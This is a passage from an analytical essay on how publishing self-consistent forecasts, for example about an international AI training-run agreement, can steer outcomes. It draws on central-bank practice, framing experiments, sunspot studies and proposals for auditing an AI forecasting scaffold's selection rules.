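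Taylor also shows how hard it was to tell what drove the differences between the Bank's scenarios. Energy prices and second-round effects could each be low, medium or high, which makes nine combinations. The Bank published only the three in which both had the same setting, so readers couldn't separate their effects. The pandemic hub avoided this problem by publishing every combination in its grid. A report on the training-run agreement would have the same problem if its optimistic scenario included both a verification body and new export controls.

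The Bank's older central forecast also had a circularity, which Taylor calls a "convoluted fixed-point problem". It assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets. If the forecast showed inflation falling below 2 per cent at the end, readers could infer that the Bank thought the path was too high and would probably set lower rates. They then had to work out what path the Bank really had in mind and what inflation would be under that path.

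Including the Bank's response doesn't entirely solve this. In an example from the Bank for International Settlements study, strong demand would raise inflation by 2 percentage points over two years, and higher interest rates halve the increase. If a central bank publishes only the forecast that includes its response, people may ask why it needs to raise rates for such a small problem. It would do better to publish the forecast with and without the response, for much the same reason that the blackout warning needs both 6 and 10 per cent.

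### Forecasts of AI policies

Researchers have begun to collect conditional forecasts about AI as well. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They also asked how each of six policies would affect economic growth and labour-force participation, the share of adults who have or are looking for work. The participants were 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

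Participants were instructed to estimate each policy's effect in isolation, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. This is the right question for a decision-maker because the answer separates the policy's effect from what its adoption would reveal about the world.

Economists expected a guaranteed federal job to increase labour force participation more than any other policy, by 1 to 2 percentage points in 2030 depending on AI progress, but only 13.7 per cent of them supported it. Retraining for displaced workers had 71.8 per cent support, although they expected it to add only about half a point when they weren't asked to assume rapid AI progress. Forecasts like these can help people choose between policies, but people still have to decide how much they care about costs and everything the forecasts leave out.

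Conditional questions also helped show what the economists disagreed about. Their forecasts for the long-run economy differed mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they had different views of how quickly AI would improve. A government that wanted to settle the argument would learn this from the conditional forecasts but not from a single overall number.

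Some of the economists' answers contradicted each other, however. An overall forecast has to be a weighted average of the forecasts for each scenario. Suppose somebody gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, expects growth of 6 per cent if it happens, and expects 2.5 per cent overall with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference in expected growth between the scenarios would alone produce a standard deviation of about 1.75 points, so no forecast for the remaining scenarios could make the answers consistent. Karger and colleagues found contradictions of this general kind in 11 to 21 per cent of the economists' distributions, depending on the question and the year. The rules for choosing between actions assume consistent inputs, so somebody has to check for contradictions first, which a Scaffold could do automatically.

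Few of the policy forecasts are likely to be tested directly, because most of the policies will probably not be adopted. Economists' median estimates of the chance that the United States would adopt each policy by the end of 2026 ranged from below 1 per cent to 15 per cent.

### How readers understand conditional forecasts

Readers may well ignore the conditions. The Bank for International Settlements study reports that the public often took central banks' verbal guidance about future interest rates as an unconditional commitment, even when the bank had explicitly tied it to economic developments. A bank that changed course for the reasons it had given in advance could still lose credibility. More than 55 per cent of the central banks in the study gave verbal guidance in the 2010s, but only 20 per cent did by 2025.

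Specialists make similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts on AI what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a given scenario best matched reality. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report, presented the answers as the probability of the scenario. After critics objected in November 2025, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This differs from a 23 per cent probability, because experts who were certain of that share could also be certain that the scenario wouldn't be the most popular choice.

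The evidence on showing forecasts as ranges is more encouraging. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of showing uncertain economic forecasts to the public and to experts, and found that fan charts were well understood. They also ran a four-stage experiment with 1,600 people in the United Kingdom, in which single forecasts were at first slightly better at keeping people's inflation expectations near the target. When a forecast turned out wrong, expectations moved away from the target, but much less among people who had seen a fan chart. McMahon and colleagues also found that people consistently underestimated how uncertain the forecasts were, and that fan charts helped them learn.

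Kostyshyna and Petersen (2025), in *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending*, found a smaller benefit among Canadian households. Giving people inflation statistics lowered their inflation expectations and their uncertainty. Adding a measure of uncertainty to the statistics had no further effect on either, although people put more probability on inflation near the range they had seen.

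These results concern uncertainty around one central forecast and may not apply to a question with two stable answers. Fan charts can't show separate peaks, as the Bank for International Settlements study points out. A fan chart for the training-run agreement would probably be centred near 0.5, where expectations are least likely to stay.

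## How the choice of what to show influences the outcome

Whoever draws such a chart could also deliberately shift expectations away from 0.5 without publishing a false number. They could leave out one of the self-consistent forecasts, list their favourite first, split that favourite into two entries or choose a different kind of report. Training the Predictor to have no preferences doesn't prevent this, because they make these choices after the Predictor has answered.

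### Calculating the steering range

The steering range measures how much a presenter can influence the outcome by choosing what to show. It is the highest probability the presenter can bring about with the permitted reports, minus the lowest. The presenter might be the author of the Scaffold's code or an editor who shortens its reports.

The range covers what a presenter could do, whether or not they ever do it. Allowing more kinds of report can never reduce it.

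To calculate it for lists, we have to assume something about how developers read them. Suppose they act on the average of the numbers they see.

A presenter who may publish any single number, true or false, can set the probability of signing anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, so the steering range is 0.8. If the number must be self-consistent, the range is 0.6, as before.

Suppose the presenter must list two of the three self-consistent forecasts but may choose which. Listing 0.2 and 0.5 gives an average of 0.35 and a 0.275 probability of signing. Listing 0.5 and 0.8 gives an average of 0.65 and a 0.725 probability. The steering range is 0.45, even though each forecast would have been accurate if published alone.

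Requiring the presenter to show all three forecasts removes that choice and produces a probability of 0.5. But the presenter may still decide what counts as one entry. They could split the optimistic forecast into "0.8, with inspections by an international body" and "0.8, with inspections by national regulators". The list would then be 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, with an average of 0.575, and the probability of signing would rise from 0.5 to 0.65. Splitting the pessimistic forecast instead would lower the probability to 0.35.

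All these numbers depend on the assumed reader. The table gives the steering range for three kinds.

| What the presenter may choose | Readers act on the average | Readers act on the midpoint of the lowest and highest | Readers act on the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single number | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One self-consistent number | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Which two of the three to list | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
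| Whether to split an entry in the complete list, and which | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting does not affect readers who act on the lowest number, but any complete list leads them to the pessimistic outcome of 0.2. If developers ignored lists, the last two rows would be zero and the probability would stay at 0.35.

Order matters if readers pay more attention to what comes first. Suppose developers give half the weight to the first entry and a quarter to each of the others. Putting 0.8 first leads to a probability of 0.65 and putting 0.2 first leads to 0.35, which is the same range as splitting. Labels can have a larger effect. If half of the developers act on whichever entry the presenter marks "reference case" and the rest act on the average, their average expectation is 0.65 when 0.8 has the label and 0.35 when 0.2 has it. The presenter then has a steering range of 0.45 without omitting or repeating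 any entry.

A presenter can also choose which kind of report to show. For each kind in the next table, that choice fully determines what the report contains.

| Report | What developers act on | Probability of signing |
|---|---|---|
| Heitzig's minimal range, 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| If-ignored forecast, read as an ordinary one | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| Visible refusal | No number | 0.30 |
| Complete list | 0.5 | 0.50 |
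| Heitzig's even-handed range, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Each method in the table has a steering range of zero when used alone, but an operator who can choose a different method for each question has a range of 0.275. Designers who adopt one of these methods to remove discretion therefore have to use it for every question, or write down in advance which questions get which method.

### How grouping changes judgements

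A list of self-consistent forecasts doesn't show how likely expectations are to settle on each one, so readers have to estimate those probabilities themselves. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied a similar task, in which people divide 100 per cent among a set of possible events. They found that people lean towards giving every listed event the same share, so the answers depend on how the possibilities are divided into events.

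Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Experimental Business Research Volume III*, report an experiment in which members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study this kind of judgement professionally, estimated the probability that the society's membership in five years would fall within each of five ranges. Half of them saw four ranges up to 1,000 and one above it, while the other half saw one range up to 1,000 and four above it. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12 per cent in the first group and 27 per cent in the second.

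In another experiment, business students judged where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. They knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index, and gave each of the four ranges they were shown a quarter of the probability. Their median probability for "4,000 or below" was therefore 25 per cent when it was a single range, and the total was 75 per cent when it was split into three. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the figures were 25 and 50 per cent.

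*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a paper about reducing this bias, models such judgements as a mixture of what a person believes and an equal division. In a simple version, with w as the weight on equal division:

- judged probability = (1 − w) × own belief + w × equal share

The equal share for "more than 1,000 members" is 20 per cent when one of the five ranges covers it and 80 per cent when four do. The experts' judgements differ by 15 points and the equal shares differ by 60, so their w is about 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 1 for the Jakarta index. These figures are rough because they compare the medians of different people.

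Readers' own views also reduce the effect of splitting an entry in the training-run list. The increase from 0.5 to 0.65 assumed readers who put all their weight on equal division. Suppose instead that developers put a weight of w on equal division and the rest on their own view, which gives the three forecasts equal weight however the presenter lists them. Splitting the optimistic forecast then raises the probability of signing to about 0.58 if w is 0.5, and to about 0.54 if w is 0.25. Splitting an entry would therefore probably work best on readers who know little about the negotiations, and would have less effect on the companies taking part.

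The bias depends more on how many separate entries an outcome is split into than on how fully it is described. Fox and Clemen asked people how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would top the next business school ranking. Naming the obvious rivals within that one answer didn't raise the probability people gave it, but giving each rival its own line raised the total. An auditor looking for this kind of steering should check how many entries a report lists before checking how they are worded.

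Leaving out possibilities can also change people's estimates. In a 1978 experiment on why a car might fail to start, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein removed some causes from a list, so that they fell under "all other causes". People raised the probability of that category by less than the removed causes had received when listed, and spread the rest over the causes still listed. Replacing the pessimistic forecast with a line about "other possibilities" might have much the same effect.

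Reporting ranges doesn't automatically remove the bias caused by how outcomes are grouped. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found it in two studies where people gave a lower and an upper probability. Trading doesn't seem to remove it either. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2013 study by Camerer, Fox and two colleagues in which, among other tests, 192 people traded bets on financial, sports and weather events. Market prices still depended on how the researchers had grouped the outcomes.

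It is less certain that these shifts in judgement change what people do. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated a related set of experiments with 603 Americans. The original experiments, by Fox and Rottenstreich, varied only the wording of the questions. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. Most of the effects on judged probability reappeared, but they were smaller. In a question about a job applicant, the median estimate was 70 per cent with one wording and 50 per cent with the other, while answers to a question about company shares showed no clear difference.

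The effect on choices disappeared in the replication, where 21 per cent of people took a risky bet under one wording and 24 per cent under the other. In the original study, the figures were 23 and 11 per cent. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the result as mixed. The lack of a replicated effect on choices is the most important gap in the evidence, because a forecast changes the outcome only if people act on it.

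Evidence from retirement savings suggests the opposite. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that Benartzi and Thaler studied 170 savings plans in which 62 per cent of the funds on offer were share funds, and found that savers had put nearly 62 per cent of their money into shares. This may be partly because employers offered the funds their staff wanted. But Benartzi and Thaler also asked university employees to divide hypothetical savings between two funds, and the most common answer was an exactly even split, whether the choice was between a share fund and a bond fund or between one of these and a balanced fund.

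### When an announcement selects the outcome

Grouping influences the outcome by changing what each reader thinks. An announcement can also influence it by giving everybody the same cue, even if nobody believes the cue contains information. Economists call such a cue a sunspot, a signal that has no direct effect on the economy and matters only because people expect others to respond to it.

Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, provided the first direct evidence that uninformative public announcements can influence which outcome a market reaches. They ran markets that could settle at either a high or a low price and announced, for example, that the forecast was high. In a call market, where traders submit orders without seeing anyone else's, prices always came to follow the announcements. In a double auction, where traders could watch bids and offers arrive, prices followed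 the announcements only occasionally. The effect also required traders to have a common understanding of what the announcements meant.

If that carries over to AI companies, a forecast would most influence which outcome happens when the companies negotiate in secret and can't see what their rivals are preparing to do. Public commitments or visible preparations would weaken that influence. The need for a shared meaning also suggests that a label such as "reference case" could matter more than the numbers beside it, since everyone can see which entry has the label and knows that everyone else can see it too.

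*Are Sunspots Learnable* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018) tested an economy that resembles the training-run example more closely. Firms become more productive when other firms employ more people, and the economy has three steady states. Some groups coordinated on irrelevant announcements and moved between the high and low states, but others appeared to settle at one of the two. An announcement therefore doesn't always determine the outcome, and a predictor that assumed it would might publish a forecast that it wrongly believed was self-consistent.

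The announcements in these experiments contained no information. Salganik and Watts (2008) tested false information in an online music market where 12,207 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Once the songs had real download counts, the researchers inverted the popularity ranking shown to some participants, so that the least popular song appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the best songs eventually recovered, so the inverted ranking as a whole didn't come true. People who saw it also downloaded fewer songs.

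An earlier experiment used the same market. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* describes how some participants chose songs with no information about other people's choices, while others could see download counts. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed data on 14,000 users and concluded that popularity influenced which songs people tried, but not which of those they downloaded. A song's position on the page also mattered.

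That would explain why good songs recovered, since people could judge a song for themselves once they had played it. Developers deciding whether to sign an agreement have less evidence of their own. They can read the draft, but its value to them depends on who else signs, which is what the forecast is about. So false or selective forecasts might have more lasting effects there than in the music market, though no experiment has tested this.

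False optimism may also be harder to correct than false pessimism. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave more than 100,000 comments on a website a fake upvote, a fake downvote or neither. Comments with a fake upvote went on to attract more upvotes. A fake downvote attracted votes of both kinds, and the upvotes made up for it. People seem to have upvoted comments that they thought others had treated unfairly, but competitors in a negotiation are unlikely to have that motive.

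There is much less evidence about forecasts made by AI. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* showed people adapting to an AI's predictions, but the predictions were about their own choices in a small task. *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* is closer in subject. It gave people messages about coming economic changes before they took risks in a computer game, but the participants were students who could win small amounts and could not lose any.

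Published scenarios about AI can reach people in power. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. It has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and lose control of AI, and one in which they slow down. The next month, US Vice President JD Vance told *The New York Times* that he had read it. That doesn't show that it changed any decision, and nobody can observe what American policy would have been without it.

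*AI 2027* takes its title from the year its writers considered the single most likely, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Either date would have been an honest summary of what they believed, so the title reflects a choice about which estimate to emphasize.

### Criteria that people can audit

Bengio and colleagues require audited criteria for choosing between self-consistent forecasts and for every other selection outside the Predictor. Acceptable criteria include a preference for the less harmful forecast, the training objective, calibration on the training data, how closely a forecast meets the self-consistency condition, and fixed sets of evaluation questions.

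Most of these criteria can't distinguish 0.2 from 0.8. The training objective and calibration describe the Predictor, so they are the same whichever forecast the Scaffold publishes. Both forecasts also meet the self-consistency condition exactly. In practice the estimates will contain small errors, so the condition might fail by 0.0002 for one forecast and 0.0003 for the other. A Scaffold that picked the closer fit would choose between a probable and an improbable agreement based on those errors.

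The remaining option is to choose the forecast that leads to the least harm. Suppose the designated harm is a serious accident, with a probability of 2 per cent if the developers sign and 6 per cent if they don't. The risk is 5.2 per cent after a forecast of 0.2 and 2.8 per cent after a forecast of 0.8, so the Scaffold publishes 0.8. Now suppose the designers are more worried about officials abusing their powers of inspection, which has a probability of 3 per cent if the developers sign and 1 per cent if they don't. The risk is then 1.4 per cent after 0.2 and 2.6 per cent after 0.8, so the Scaffold publishes 0.2. Either version of the code would be explicit and could pass an audit.

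Bengio and colleagues call defining harm very difficult. They write that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their own definition doesn't need to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis.

That is more convincing when the guardrail vetoes forecasts than when the Scaffold ranks them. If the system refuses, the probability of signing is 0.30 and the accident risk is 4.8 per cent. Publishing 0.2 raises the log-odds of an accident by only 0.08, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.4 would allow any of the three forecasts. Small differences in harm don't change whether a forecast is vetoed, so small mistakes in defining harm don't either. A ranking depends on every difference, so it would still choose 0.8 if the two forecasts differed in accident risk by a thousandth of a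 percentage point.

The requirement also needs extending before it can cover lists. The 2026 design doesn't release lists, so it has no order or labels to audit. A Scaffold that published lists would need written criteria for when two forecasts count as one entry, which entry comes first and what each label means. It would also need criteria for the short summary that most people will read.

### Fixed rules, complete lists and random order

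Heitzig would choose what to show using a rule that ignores consequences. He calls his minimal report agency-neutral, because the system has no choice left to make, and value-symmetric, because it favours neither high nor low probabilities. The report isn't always even-handed, but he regards agency-neutrality as the property required for safety.

A harm-based tie-break could also leave the system nothing to choose if someone fixed the rule in advance. The disagreement between the two approaches is therefore mostly about value symmetry.

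Fixing any rule early limits how its author can use it, because someone who wants this particular agreement may not know which rule will favour it and must apply the same rule to questions where they want the opposite. The minimal report still depends on the refusal baseline, which can decide the outcome near a tipping point. A rule about answers also doesn't control which questions an operator publicises. If the forecast is 0.8 for a limit among the three largest developers and 0.2 for a limit among all the leading ones, the operator can publicise whichever question it prefers. Publishing a log of every question and answer would expose this selection, though newspapers would still choose which to report.

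Complete lists remove the steering range of 0.45 that came from omitting forecasts. To prevent splitting as well, the rule could allow one entry for each distinct probability, so that 0.8 appears once however many routes lead to it. Somebody would then have to decide whether 0.79 and 0.81 are distinct, and whether unstable forecasts belong on the list. Leaving out the unstable middle forecast makes no difference in the training-run example, because the average is 0.5 with or without it. In the bank-run example, where the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, leaving out the unstable 0.6 lowers the probability of a run from about 0.52 to 0.48.

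Random order prevents a presenter from choosing what comes first, but the order still affects the outcome. If readers give the first entry half the weight and all see the same random order, the probability of signing is equally likely to be 0.35, 0.5 or 0.65. A presenter who can't influence the draw has no steering range, but the draw can still change the probability by up to 30 percentage points. Giving each reader a separate random order would make the effects roughly cancel out, unless a newspaper reprinted one version and many readers saw the same order.

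The draw also has to be public. An operator who wants 0.8 first and can secretly draw up to three times will get it about 70 per cent of the time. Using numbers from a public lottery held after the list is final would prevent this.

A lottery could even choose between the forecasts 0.2 and 0.8. That would be agency-neutral and value-symmetric, and Duffy and Fisher's experiments suggest that people can coordinate on an arbitrary signal. But something close to a coin toss would then settle the prospects of an international agreement, and developers who knew this might refuse to go along with it.

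### Letting people choose

The Scaffold could instead show a committee all the self-consistent forecasts and let its members choose which one to publish. This restores the full steering range of 0.6 and gives it to the committee. That is clearly appealing for such a consequential decision, because the members can explain their choice and be dismissed for it.

Using a committee also brings back the original difficulty. Those best qualified to judge an agreement between AI developers include the developers, who have money at stake, and governments that are already negotiating over it. Committee members would know all the forecasts before anyone else, and that knowledge would be valuable to an investor. They are also readers, so whoever prepares their briefing can influence them by how the forecasts are ordered, grouped and labeled.

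If the committee publicly explains its choice, developers will react to the explanation as well as the forecast. A statement such as "We published 0.8 because we want the agreement to succeed" could rally supporters or annoy everyone else. As with paired forecasts, enough resistance could mean that no optimistic forecast is self-consistent. The Scaffold would therefore have to test each forecast together with the committee's statement before release. Keeping the reasons secret would avoid this, but then nobody could hold the committee to account.

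### Should the choice depend on consequences?

The case for choosing openly on the basis of values is strongest when almost everybody wants the same outcome. Suppose a troubled bank would have a 62 per cent chance of a run if the system refused to give a forecast. Heitzig's minimal range would then be 62 to 90 per cent, and if readers acted on its midpoint, the chance of a run would be about 78 per cent. A forecast of 10 per cent would be just as truthful and would leave the risk at 10 per cent. It would be hard to justify the range to depositors on the grounds that it was neutral.

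Supporters of this view can also point out that a rule for choosing what to show affects the outcome even if it ignores consequences, as the gap between the results of Heitzig's two ranges shows. With a harm-based criterion, people at least know what the system is trying to achieve, so they can argue about it.

The case against a harm-based rule is strongest when people disagree about what they want, as they do about limits on AI. If a widely trusted predictor applied a single definition of harm, it would push the outcomes of many questions in the same direction, and companies and governments would lobby hard to influence that definition. Both approaches require estimates of how people would react to a forecast, but a harm-based rule also requires estimates of harm, and errors or hidden preferences in those could influence the choice too.

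Choosing forecasts by their consequences may also damage trust, because developers who know that the system publishes whichever truthful forecast it considers safest may start to treat its forecasts as advocacy. If open selection reduced their trust below the level required for the forecast of 0.8 to come true, the system would have no choice left to make. Secret selection might preserve trust for longer, but only by misleading people about how the system works.

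A reasonable compromise is to use values to rule out some forecasts but not to rank the rest. Designers would agree on a short list of harms in advance, and the Scaffold would remove any self-consistent forecast that raised the risk of one of them too far. It would then publish all the remaining forecasts by a fixed rule. For the training-run question, with accidents as the harm, this veto removes nothing, and publishing the complete list leads to a probability of 0.5. For the troubled bank, the veto removes 0.9 and leaves 0.1 and 0.6, and readers who act on the average of those two bring the risk of a run down to about 30 per cent.

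That is much better than 78 per cent but much worse than 10, so the compromise gives up some safety to reduce control over the answer. It also works only if people can agree on the harms before they know which forecasts the veto will remove. A company that opposed limits on AI, for example, would have a reason to push for "excessive regulation" to be on the list.
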